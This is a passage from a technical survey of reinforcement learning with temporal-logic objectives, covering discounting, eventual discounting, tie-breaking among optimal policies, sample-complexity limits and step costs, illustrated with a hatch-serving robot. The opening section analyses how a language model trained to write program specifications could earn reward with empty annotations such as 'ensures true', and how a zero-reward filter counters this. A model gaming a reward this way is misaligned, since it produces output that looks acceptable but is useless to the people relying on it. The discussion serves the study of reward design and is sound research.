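The reward has four stages. A candidate earns 0.05 if its code can be extracted from the model's answer, 0.15 more if it compiles, and 0.30 more if it verifies. A verified candidate can earn up to another 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs, which Huang and colleagues create by running the program on real inputs and altering the results. For example, if a program returns the largest element of a list, a specification that only requires the answer to be at least as large as every element accepts 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

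Without further safeguards, the empty annotation "ensures true" receives a reward of 0.50 even though it rejects no wrong output. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification receives 0.20. Training compares each candidate's reward with the average for its group of eight. If seven candidates are such attempts and one is empty, the average is about 0.24, so training makes the empty answer more likely and the other seven less likely. Huang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to favour empty annotations and need many updates to rediscover informative ones.

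The remedy is to give zero reward to candidates with annotations such as "ensures true" or "requires false". The average reward in the same group of eight then falls to 0.175, and the serious attempts score above it. A nearly empty specification could still pass this filter. For a list of non-negative numbers, "the result is not negative" is almost uninformative, but it would earn 0.50 for verifying unless the filter recognized it as trivial.

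The paper does not isolate the effect of this penalty, because its ablations remove other parts of the reward. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rejected 19.1 per cent of them, down from 22.2 per cent. Without the reward for verification, it rejected 29.4 per cent, but fewer of its specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism for the problem, but they don't report how often any model wrote an empty specification.

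Designers can apply the wrong-output test to temporal formulas by writing down a few runs that should not count as success, such as Park's, and checking whether the formula rejects them. GF s fails this test because it accepts Park's run.

### How often it happens

The best-known figure for how often specifications pass vacuously comes from hardware verification. According to Ball and Kupferman, Beer and colleagues reported that about 20 per cent of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Later experience was more mixed. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that vacuities are common in published specifications of a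 kind used for synthesis.

None of these figures covers learned policies, and no comparable rate for reinforcement learning seems to exist. This is partly because researchers usually report satisfaction probability and task reward, and a robot parked at hatch A has a satisfaction probability of 1.

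## How does the discount factor decide which satisfying policy is learned?

The simplest substitute for satisfaction probability pays a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, pays nothing otherwise, and discounts every step in the usual way. Jackermeier and Abate write this objective as

E[Σ γᵗ · 1(qₜ is accepting)],

where qₜ is the automaton's state at step t. For GF s, the robot earns 1 at every step on which it stands at a hatch. This reward breaks the tie between Park, Round and Late, but not in favour of Round.

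### The return of a cycle

Suppose a policy visits an accepting state once every k steps. Counting from its first visit, it earns 1 now, γᵏ at the next visit, γ²ᵏ at the one after, and so on. Call the total R. After k steps the agent is back where it started with the same future ahead of it, so R = 1 + γᵏR, which gives

R = 1/(1 − γᵏ).

Park has k = 1, Round has k = 2 and Late has k = 100.

| Policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
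|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Round | 5.26 | 50.3 | 500.3 |
| Late | 1.00 | 1.58 | 10.5 |

Late has a low return because, at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to 0.37 of its value. Measuring the return from step 0 lowers it further, since Late's first reward comes at step 100. The returns are then 99 for Park, 49.7 for Round and 0.58 for Late.

So discounting fixes the problem of lateness, but for every γ between 0 and 1 it rewards doing too little. The factor 1/(1 − γᵏ) falls as k grows, so among cycles that the agent can reach equally soon and with equal probability, the shortest has the highest return. Park's return is 1 + γ times Round's. This ratio approaches 2 as γ approaches 1, because Park is at a hatch on every step and Round on every other step. With γ close to 0 the two returns are nearly equal, but Park's is still higher.

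The shuttle between A and cell 1 also has k = 2 and earns exactly what Round earns. If the robot could not stand still, these two policies would tie for the highest return, and which one is learned would depend on something other than the discount factor.

Discounting also favours irregular service over regular service at the same average rate. At γ = 0.99, the random version of Late has a return of 1.98, compared with 1.58 for Late, because its occasional quick visits add more to the return than its long waits take away.

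### When the shorter cycle is also the riskier one

So far every policy has satisfied the formula with probability 1, and the discount has only chosen among equals. It can also choose a policy that satisfies the formula less often. Voloshin and colleagues show this with two actions. Action A leads for certain to a cycle that visits an accepting state every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B. Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher return whenever

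α(1 + γ) > 1, or γ > 1/α − 1.

In the version in Jackermeier and Abate's appendix, α is 0.99 and the threshold is about 0.0101, which is below practically any discount factor used in practice. At γ = 0.99, the certain cycle has a return of 50.3 and the gamble has a return of 99, so an agent that maximizes return takes the gamble and fails in one run in a hundred, although the certain cycle never fails.

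Voloshin and colleagues conclude that no γ avoids this kind of short-sightedness. This is true across environments, because whatever γ the designer fixes, the agent prefers the gamble for some values of α between 1/(1 + γ) and 1. In this particular environment, a γ below 0.0101 would avoid the problem, though such an agent would hardly look beyond its next step.

Making the agent more patient doesn't help. As γ approaches 1, the break-even value of α falls to one half, because comparing returns then amounts to comparing average reward per step, which is 1/2 for A and α for B. At γ = 0.99 the agent accepts any chance of success above 50.25 per cent. The longer the certain cycle, the more probability of success the agent can give up. Suppose the only sure way to keep serving a hatch takes 100 steps per visit, as Late does, and the alternative is a risky door with a parking place behind it.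 The break-even chance is then (1 − γ)/(1 − γ¹⁰⁰), which is about 0.016 at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximizes this return would accept a 98 per cent chance of never serving a hatch.

### Tasks that the agent completes once

For a task such as F a, the discounted return depends on when the agent finishes. Suppose a robot must deliver one parcel and can take either of two routes. The short one takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the long one takes 20 steps and always succeeds. If the robot earns 1 on delivery and the episode then ends, the returns are 0.9γ² and γ²⁰. Letting it collect 1 at every step after delivery multiplies both returns by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. The long route has the higher return only if γ¹⁸ > 0.9, or γ above about 0.9942. At γ = 0.99 the returns are 0.88 for the short route and 0.82 for the long one, so the robot takes the short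 one.

In this task, any γ above the threshold gives the probability-optimal choice. But a designer who raises γ to protect a one-off delivery also makes the agent more willing to gamble in the recurring task with actions A and B.

The effect of discounting also depends on when the episode ends. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a reward of 1 given only at the end of the episode, if the formula holds. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted return is γᴴ times the satisfaction probability. This factor is the same for all policies, so discounting doesn't change their ranking, and the robot would take the long route at any γ. If episodes stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, earlier successes add more to the return, so a policy that succeeds sooner can have a higher expected return even if it is no more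 likely to satisfy the formula.

The same paper gives a sufficient condition for keeping this distortion below a chosen ξ:

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

For the two routes, H is 20, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires γ of at least 0.9947. This is slightly stricter than the exact threshold of 0.9942 because the bound leaves out the small discounting loss on the short route. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, γ must be at least 0.99999. The bound also requires a known H, which a task like GF s doesn't have because it has no last step.

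### Why DeepLTL discounts every step anyway

Jackermeier and Abate know this but still discount every step in DeepLTL, their method for training one agent to carry out formulas it has not seen before. They do so for efficiency. Eventual discounting, the alternative, discounts only at accepting visits, so it gives the same return to every policy that is certain to reach a, whether that takes ten steps or ten thousand. They argue that in practice people often prefer the quicker policy even if it succeeds slightly less often. They grant that the best policy under full discounting may not be probability-optimal, but expect it generally to have a high satisfaction probability. That is plausible for many tasks, but their appendix example shows that it is not guaranteed. In that example, at 0.998, the largest discount factor they use, a cycle with a 51 per cent chance of success would outrank the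 one that is certain to succeed.

The agent trains on short sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, never on a whole formula. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid, and either outcome ends the episode. At test time, the method lists the paths through the formula's automaton that lead to accepting cycles and picks the one with the highest learned value. The discount therefore influences which way of satisfying the formula the agent chooses, as well as how quickly it does so. Given "reach green or reach yellow", the agent tends to go to the region it can reach sooner, unless the way there is too risky.

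The penalty of −1 makes the agent somewhat more careful. In the parcel example, if a failed delivery incurs this penalty after two steps, the short route returns 0.9γ² − 0.1γ² = 0.8γ². The long route then has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.988, compared with 0.994 without the penalty.

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods. LTL2Action feeds the formula's syntax tree to a neural network. GCRL-LTL learns to reach one proposition at a time and plans a route through the automaton. The tests used a grid of letters (LetterWorld), a simulated robot among coloured zones (ZoneEnv) and a plane with overlapping regions (FlatWorld). The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps to completion for four of the tasks.

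| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld: several letters, partly in order | 0.41, 40.3 steps | 1.00, 20.7 steps | 1.00, 12.2 steps |
| LetterWorld: six stages, each with a letter to avoid | 0.13, 56.4 steps | 0.62, 30.6 steps | 0.95, 24.9 steps |
| ZoneEnv: green, then yellow while avoiding blue; also magenta | 0.60, 424 steps | 0.85, 452 steps | 0.92, 303 steps |
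| FlatWorld: yellow, or a green-blue overlap and then orange, with a condition on blue | 0.56, 48.9 steps | 0.64, 17.8 steps | 1.00, 37.0 steps |

DeepLTL had the highest or joint highest success rate on each of the sixteen complex finite tasks in the main comparison, ranging from 0.86 to 1.00. The first row gives the clearest evidence on speed, because GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL both always succeed there and DeepLTL needs about 40 per cent fewer steps. The last row is harder to interpret because failed runs have no completion time, so a method that finishes only the easier episodes can look fast.

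For tasks that never end, the paper reports the average number of accepting visits per episode. On six GF tasks, DeepLTL averaged 1.3 to 2.6 times as many as GCRL-LTL, for example 17.8 against 6.7 on one LetterWorld task. This measure is reasonable for "visit blue and green infinitely often", since the automaton accepts only after the agent has been to both regions. It would be a poor measure for GF s, where Park would score higher than Round.

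None of these gains is evidence for full discounting, because all three methods used the same discount factor in each environment (0.94 in LetterWorld, 0.998 in ZoneEnv and 0.98 in FlatWorld). The methods differ mainly in how they represent the task and plan, and Jackermeier and Abate credit their results to that. They describe how to train DeepLTL with eventual discounting but leave the experiment to future work, so we don't know how many steps full discounting saves or how much it lowers the probability of satisfying the formula.

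In the parcel example without a failure penalty, only the largest of those three discount factors would make the robot take the long, certain route.

### Why no discount factor is safe everywhere

We calculated the thresholds so far from known route lengths and probabilities. A learner usually doesn't know these, and the right γ can depend on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

Replace the robot's long route with a stiff door. Each push opens it with probability p, and a failed push does no harm. A robot that keeps pushing gets through eventually with probability 1, however small p is, so pushing is probability-optimal. Its return is

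pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ),

which at p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 is only about 0.50. The short route, which succeeds with probability 0.9 in 2 steps, returns 0.88. For pushing to win, γ has to exceed about 0.9989 if p is 0.01 and about 0.99989 if p is 0.001. Each time the door gets ten times stiffer, 1 − γ has to become ten times smaller. There is no γ below 1 that works for every door.

Measuring p first doesn't solve the problem, because a door that hasn't opened after a thousand pushes may be stiff or locked. Yang and colleagues prove a general theorem about this difficulty in learning LTL objectives, which holds whatever reward or algorithm the learner uses.

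A learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ the user picks, it has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples it uses must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. A formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. For example, "a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, but F a, G a and GF a are not.

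The proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal h with probability p at each step and the second leads to a dead end q with probability p. In the other environment the actions are swapped. The rest of the time the agent stays in g. For the task F h, the right action succeeds with certainty and the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen at least one exit from g, it can only guess which environment it is in. The probability of seeing one within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which leads to the requirement

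N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. p can be arbitrarily small while the number of states stays the same, so no fixed number of samples is enough for all environments.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary by choosing labels to suit each formula. For GF s, g and h are labelled as hatches and q as corridor. Apart from runs that never leave g, which have probability 0, a run satisfies GF s exactly when it reaches h, so learning GF s here is as hard as learning F h. They also tested several published learning algorithms on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

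This result does not apply to discounted reward. Perez and colleagues explain that a small change in transition probabilities makes only a small change in a discounted return, so a learner doesn't need to detect very rare events. But a rare event can decide whether the formula is satisfied. In the building where each move has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the robot for good, Round satisfies GF s with probability 0, yet the risk of jamming lowers its discounted return at γ = 0.99 only from 50.251 to 50.246. The discounted objective is easier to learn because it gives almost no weight to the distant future, when the jam that makes the formula false will probably happen.

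### What a learner has to assume

Yang and colleagues list four ways around their result. A designer can restrict the task to finitary formulas, accept whatever guarantee the samples allow (which may be empty), change the objective to something that resembles LTL but is easier to learn, or assume something about the environment. Work that keeps the original objective usually makes such an assumption.

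It is common to assume a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min. With such a bound, the agent can infer that a door that has stayed shut for long enough is probably locked. Perez and colleagues instead assume a bound T on settling time, which is roughly the number of steps within which a run visits each state of its final set twice, with high probability. Their algorithm encourages exploration by treating every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it were certain to succeed, and it stops when its best policy no longer uses such actions. In a small grid world with 12 product states and T = 19, the algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every run they observed produced an optimal policy.

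T can be derived from p_min, but the general formula gives a very loose bound. For an environment with five states, a p_min of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the bound is about 3.7 million steps.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, use similar knowledge to choose the discount factor itself. They modify the reward so that an accepting visit pays at most a small amount U, and a visit that pays r discounts everything after it by 1 − r. Other steps are worth γ each. An agent that stays in an accepting state forever then collects a total of 1, so frequent visits can't pile up an unlimited return. For the remaining parameters they propose

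U = 1/C₀ and γ = 1 − 1/(C₀N + C₁).

C₀ is the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets trapped where it can no longer satisfy the formula. C₁ is the expected number of non-accepting states a run passes through before it reaches a region where it will keep satisfying the formula, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits in that region. A designer who doesn't know these values can use the number of states divided by p_min for C₀ and C₁, and the number of states for N. In the test environment, C₀ and C₁ are about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Consistent with these values, learning failed to reach the optimal policy with γ = 0.9 or with U = 0.5, while a more cautious γ of 0.995 did no harm.

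The recipe looks too lenient for the choice between actions A and B, though. That environment has five states and a p_min of 0.01, so the bounds give U = 0.002 and γ of about 0.9997. By direct calculation, the certain cycle then returns about 0.86 and the gamble 0.99, so the agent still gambles. With this U, γ would have to exceed about 0.99998 for the agent to choose the certain cycle. The recipe doesn't account for how close the two satisfaction probabilities are, and here they differ by only 0.01.

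*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of reward and also assumes a finite environment. It describes guarantees for continuous states and actions, such as those of a physical robot, as an open problem.

Another line of work avoids the discount factor. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies whether LTL objectives can be translated into rewards without knowing the transition probabilities, so that the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) presents a translation to average reward per step that preserves optimality. But as Perez and colleagues point out, average reward is as sensitive to tiny transition probabilities as LTL is, so such a translation can't by itself restore a guarantee after a fixed number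 of samples.

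## What selects a policy when the reward keeps the tie exact?

Because discounting every step favours short cycles, several papers change where the discount applies. The cleanest of their rewards gives Park, Round and Late exactly the same return, so something other than the reward must determine which policy the robot learns.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

Hahn and colleagues began by adding a target state to the product MDP. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is just below 1, and otherwise continues as usual. The only reward is 1 for reaching the target. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions forever reaches the target with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are.

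The drawback is that the reward comes late. At ζ = 0.99 the robot needs 100 hatch visits on average, which takes Park 100 steps, Round 199 and Late 10,000. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, fix this by paying 1 at every accepting transition until the lottery ends the run. The chance of surviving the first i draws is ζⁱ. The lottery can therefore go, and the agent simply earns ζⁱ for an accepting transition that follows i earlier ones. A run with infinitely many visits earns

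1 + ζ + ζ² + … = 1/(1 − ζ),

and a run with only n visits earns (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ). Multiplying the expected return by 1 − ζ gives the probability of reaching the target in the lottery version. (One line of the paper's theorem divides where it should multiply, but the displayed equation and the proof have it right.)

Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the same sum, except that it counts accepting states while Hahn and colleagues count accepting transitions. The reward at step i is Γᵢ in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, where Γᵢ is γ raised to the number of earlier visits to accepting states.

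With ζ or γ at 0.99, Park, Round and Late each earn 100. A guaranteed cycle earns 100 and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of success earns 99, so the ranking now agrees with satisfaction probability.

### How far the return can stray from the probability

Let P be a policy's satisfaction probability, V its return under eventual discounting, and n the number of accepting visits on a run that fails. Then

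(1 − γ)V = P + (1 − P) · E[1 − γⁿ, given that the run fails].

The last term is an error. It credits failing runs for the visits they made before they failed. Because 1 − γⁿ is at most n · log(1/γ), the error is at most log(1/γ) · O, where O is the expected number of accepting visits on failing runs. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that the policy with the highest return falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

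2 log(1/γ) · sup O,

where sup O is the largest O that any policy has. Their own inequality supports the bound without the 2, because the error can raise a policy's return but never lower it. If failing runs make at most 5 visits on average, the stated bound is about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

The error can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the robot can run on an old battery that lasts for exactly 100 hatch visits, or try a door that leads to mains power with probability 0.5 and otherwise locks the robot out for good. The battery never satisfies GF s, but at γ = 0.99 it earns 63.4 and the door earns 50. The door earns more only when γ exceeds about 0.9931. Hahn and colleagues prove that a threshold like this exists in every finite environment, but finding it generally requires knowing the transition probabilities, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular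 Objectives* points out.

Sometimes the threshold is impractical. In the building where each move has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the robot, Round's satisfaction probability is 0, but the robot makes about 500,000 hatch visits before it jams. At γ = 0.99, Round earns 99.98, against 100 for Park. Getting the stated bound down to 0.05 would take a γ of about 0.99999995. Voloshin and colleagues concede that some failing policies look optimal "until the heat death of the universe". They add that computers have finite precision and can represent only finitely many policies, which makes sup O finite. That is true, but a finite sup O can still be too large for the bound to be useful, as the 500,000 visits show.

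The tie is also exact only among policies that are certain to succeed. Suppose two ramps lead into the building and each drops the robot into the stairwell with probability 0.1, but one passes a hatch just before the drop. Both satisfy the formula with probability 0.9, but the ramp with the hatch earns 90.1 on average and the other earns 90.

### Two discount factors and a counter

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and multiplies everything after it by γ_B. Every other state pays nothing and multiplies everything after it by γ, which is much closer to 1. Counted from its first hatch visit, a robot that returns every k steps earns

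R = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γᵏ⁻¹).

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, Park earns 1, Round about 0.990 and Late about 0.506. All three returns tend to 1 as γ tends to 1, but Park is strictly best at any γ below 1, so a learner that exactly maximizes this return chooses Park.

The return R depends on the size of 1 − γ relative to 1 − γ_B, since it is close to 1/(1 + (k − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)). The ratio here is 0.01, so 99 steps in the corridor reduce Late's return by about half. Raising γ to 0.999999 lifts Late's return to 0.990. A designer who raises γ_B to protect the ranking of risky policies has to raise γ even further, and Voloshin and colleagues count this dependence as a reason to prefer a single discount.

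Shao and Kwiatkowska generalize the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues by adding a counter. The product MDP records how many accepting states the run has visited, up to a limit K, and the reward for each accepting visit grows with this count, to at most U. In their experiments, the reward is U · n/K after n visits. Setting K = 0 and U = 1 − γ_B gives the original scheme.

The counter is meant for environments with tempting dead ends. In one example, a row of accepting cells lies beside the start but leads to a trap, while the route that can satisfy the formula runs through a gate that opens only by chance. Small early rewards keep the learner from committing to the row. The counter doesn't affect which policies are optimal if U is small enough and γ large enough, but at a fixed γ it widens the gaps a little. With U = 0.01, γ = 0.9999 and K = 10, Late drops from 0.506 to about 0.48, because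 the larger rewards arrive only after several long waits.

The counter sped up learning on all three test tasks, but much of the gain came from a different technique. At each step, the learner also updates its estimates as if the automaton had been in each of its other states. On an office task, learning converged in 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 with these extra updates alone, and 27.5 with both.

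### Paying for one listed cycle

Average reward per step can also respect satisfaction probability, but only if the reward has memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows why with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that makes the visit and then idles at home forever gets the same long-run average as one that never left home.

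The paper's reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards, therefore also tracks the formula's automaton. The construction lists accepting end components in which each state has exactly one allowed action, and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it keeps to the listed action. Rewarding every step inside an accepting end component would not be enough, because the robot could collect that reward while sitting in the corridor. When the possible transitions are known in advance, a single deviation ends all reward. When they aren't, the machine records the transitions the agent has seen and resumes the reward when the agent discovers a new one.

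No policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the best attainable values of the two are equal. A policy that maximizes the reward is therefore probability-optimal, but many probability-optimal policies earn nothing. In the robot's building, a listed component can only be a single hatch with "stay" or a shuttle between two neighbouring cells. Round turns left in cell 1 on one pass and right on the next, so it deviates from any list and its average reward is 0. Late also deviates, because it waits in the corridor. If the list puts parking at A ahead of the shuttle between A and cell 1, Park earns 1 and the shuttle earns 0. If it puts the shuttle first, the shuttle earns 1 and Park earns 0. In this translation, the tie is therefore broken by the order of a list that the designer may never look at.

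| Reward | Park | Round | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 1.58 |
| ζ scheme or eventual discounting at 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two discounts, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.506 |
| Counter, U = 0.01, γ = 0.9999, K = 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Average reward over a list | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted returns count from the first hatch visit.

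### Thirteen equal numbers

Eventual discounting removes the objective's bias towards short cycles, but training still has to end with one policy, so the details of the training procedure determine which one. The example of the robot's building shows how much those details can matter.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, which is the return from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Under eventual discounting at 0.99, all thirteen allowed actions in the five cells have a value of exactly 100. This includes staying in the corridor, because waiting one more step does not lower the return. The learned policy takes the action with the highest value, and programs commonly settle ties by taking the first one in the list. In such programs, the order in which the programmer listed the actions determines the policy.

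| Order of actions | What the robot does | Probability of GF s |
|---|---|---|
| left, stay, right | parks at A | 1 |
| left, right, stay | shuttles between A and cell 1 | 1 |
| right, stay, left | parks at C | 1 |
| right, left, stay | shuttles between C and cell 2 | 1 |
| stay first | never leaves the corridor | 0 |

No order produces Round. The policy in the last row is suboptimal, so it falls outside the tied set. Waiting is harmless at any single step, but a robot that waits at every step never reaches a hatch. The two-discount scheme avoids this because waiting multiplies the return by 0.9999, though the margin is only about 0.0001.

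If the robot instead chooses at random among tied actions at every step, it wanders, serves all three rooms infinitely often, and spends 7/13 of its time at hatches.

In practice, estimates are rarely exactly equal, and their starting values matter. Suppose they all start at 0 and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its new target. After 200 steps of parking at A, the estimate for "stay" has reached about 18. After 200 steps of shuttling, the estimate for leaving A has reached only about 5. Both estimates would approach 100 with more updates, but a robot that has tried each for this long will park. Starting at 0 also keeps the robot from idling, because the estimate for waiting in the corridor is always below that of the best alternative.

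High starting values, which researchers use to encourage exploration, can instead discourage it. If every estimate starts at 200, the estimate for waiting never falls, because each update compares it with the best estimate in the same cell, which is the estimate for waiting itself, so the robot waits forever. Under two discounts with γ = 0.9999, the same error fades, but it takes about 69,000 updates to halve. Shao and Kwiatkowska start their estimates at 2U, which is 0.2 with their settings and well below the highest attainable return of 1. They also use γ = 0.99, which would correct an error of this kind much sooner.

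Exploration can favour one optimal policy over another if the method includes the agent's random actions when it evaluates a policy. Suppose cell 2 has a trapdoor that the robot never needs to use, and exploration opens it on 2.5 per cent of the steps the robot spends there. Round passes through cell 2 twice in every loop, so its return under eventual discounting falls from 100 to about 45, counting only these accidents. Park never enters cell 2, so the robot learns to park, even though the two policies are equally good once exploration is switched off. Plain Q-learning largely avoids this bias because its updates assume that the agent will act greedily from the next step on.

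Many methods also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable actions. If the bonus only pushes the action probabilities in each state towards equality, a robot with thirteen equal values becomes the wanderer. If the bonus is part of the return, it can pull the robot towards the random version of Late. A robot that leaves a corridor cell with probability p at each step collects a total bonus of roughly 1 + ln(1/p) per wait, in units of the bonus weight, and eventual discounting doesn't reduce it. The total is about 1.4 at p = 0.5 and 5.6 at p = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p falls.

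Neural networks also introduce errors. When the true values are equal, a 1% error is enough to determine which action is chosen, and because a network gives similar estimates for similar inputs, the same error can bias the choice across a whole region. The form of the policy matters too. For continuous actions, Voloshin and colleagues train a policy that adds random noise to each action. In one task, where the agent must reach a yellow region and stay there, the noise's standard deviation never falls below 0.3. Each action moves the agent by a tenth of the action's size, so the agent's position jitters by about 0.03 per step in each direction. Training should therefore favour stopping well inside the region, although the formula is equally satisfied at its edge.

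There is little direct evidence on these mechanisms. Shao and Kwiatkowska vary U, γ and K and record satisfaction probability, but that can't show which optimal policy a run found. Voloshin and colleagues show a path taken by the final policy for most of their tasks and judge that the agents do what the formulas specify, but several of these formulas require a loop between two regions and so allow fewer trivial loops. The closest thing to a test is Bacchiani's FrozenLake audit, in which two rewards with the same optimal policies produced different behaviour.

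### Episodes that end

Park, Round and Late have equal returns when rewards are summed over infinite runs, but training runs are finite. Braun (2021), in *Getting to school on time*, notes that practitioners often train agents for endless tasks in a series of finite episodes, mostly so that the agent learns to do well from its starting states. If the learner adds up rewards only to the end of the episode, it again prefers frequent visits.

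With ζ = 0.99 and an episode of 200 steps, Park makes 200 visits, Round makes 100 and Late makes 2. The table gives their returns for this episode length and two longer ones.

| Steps per episode | Park | Round | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.6 | 63.4 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.4 |

Late needs about 46,000 steps to collect 99 per cent of its full return, and Park needs 459. The lottery version has the same problem. Its chance of giving the reward within 200 steps is 0.866 for Park, 0.634 for Round and 0.02 for Late, which are the returns in the first row divided by 100. Rewarding every visit gives the learner earlier feedback, but it doesn't change how a short episode ranks the three policies.

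Voloshin and colleagues train on episodes of 20 to 500 steps. When they improve the policy directly from the returns of its own runs, they sum the rewards only up to the last step. In one of their tasks, the agent must alternate between a yellow and a red region, and each episode lasts 50 steps. At a discount of 0.99, a loop that accepts every 10 steps would earn 4.90 per episode and one that accepts every 25 steps would earn 1.99, although both would earn 100 on an infinite run.

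This penalizes delay, which may be welcome, but it also penalizes Round. A smaller ζ shrinks the effect, and at ζ = 0.9 Park and Round both earn 10.0 in 200 steps. But a smaller ζ also lets a doomed run catch up with a safe one sooner. The battery earns more than the door after 69 visits at ζ = 0.99 and after only 7 at ζ = 0.9.

Q-learning can avoid the cut-off because it updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state rather than from the sum of later rewards. Its estimates still approach the infinite-run values if it keeps trying every action and doesn't treat the last step of an episode as the end of the task. However, the shuttle's estimate still rises more slowly, so a learner that stops early tends to park.

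Another option is to train without resets, as Kazemi and colleagues do with a form of Q-learning for average reward. They found it competitive with Q-learning on the rewards of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues. They tuned the settings by hand for speed and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. The policies Park and Round would both pass that check for GF s.

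## Can a step cost or a second objective break the tie without weakening the task?

A designer who doesn't want accidents of training to pick the policy can add a second criterion. The simplest is a cost c for every step. In the two-route parcel task, the short route takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the long one takes 20 steps and always succeeds. If a delivery earns 1 and nothing is discounted, the short route is worth 0.9 − 2c and the long one 1 − 20c. The long route wins only if

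18c < 0.1, or c below about 0.0056.

Below this threshold, the robot chooses a 20-step route over an equally reliable 30-step one and delivers just as often as before, as the designer hoped. Above it, the robot gives up one delivery in ten to save 18 steps, so the cost has changed the task. If the robot can also end the run by driving into a stairwell one step away, it does so when c exceeds 0.9.

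In general, c has to be smaller than the difference in success probability divided by the difference in expected steps. A designer rarely knows either number. The stiff door opens with probability p at each push, so the robot needs 1/p pushes on average. Pushing beats the short route only if c is below about 0.001 when p is 0.01, and below about 0.0001 when p is 0.001. As with the discount factor, no single value of c works for every door.

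In a task that never ends, a uniform step cost doesn't even break the tie, because Park, Round and Late all incur c at every step forever. To separate them, the designer has to assign some actions a higher cost than others, or measure the cost against something other than time.

### Satisfying the formula first

A lexicographic objective avoids the threshold. The agent first maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, then minimizes cost only among the policies that reach this maximum. It therefore never accepts a lower probability of success to reduce cost, however high the cost is.

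For a task that ends, such as F a in a known environment, the method has three steps.

1. Compute x(s), the highest probability of success from each state s, with the linear program used for probability-optimal policies.
2. In each state, keep only the actions for which the expected value of x at the next state equals x(s).
3. Among policies that use these actions, minimize the expected number of steps on the runs that succeed.

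The third step uses only successful runs, because a run that never reaches the goal has no finite length. It excludes the other runs by multiplying the probability of each move from s to s′ by x(s′)/x(s). The third step also deals with the robot that waits in the corridor forever. Waiting passes the second step because it doesn't lower x, but each extra step of waiting makes the run longer.

This strictness means that the robot takes the long route even if the short one fails only once in a million deliveries. In the example with two doors, it still goes to the closet, however much the second objective favours the main building. A learner also can't establish an exact tie from samples, so it needs a tolerance. Voloshin and colleagues (2022) ask for a policy whose satisfaction probability is within a chosen error of the best, and whose cost is close to the lowest cost among policies that maximize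 that probability. A tolerance also gives up some satisfaction probability, but the designer knows in advance how much, whereas the loss from a step cost depends on the lengths of the routes.

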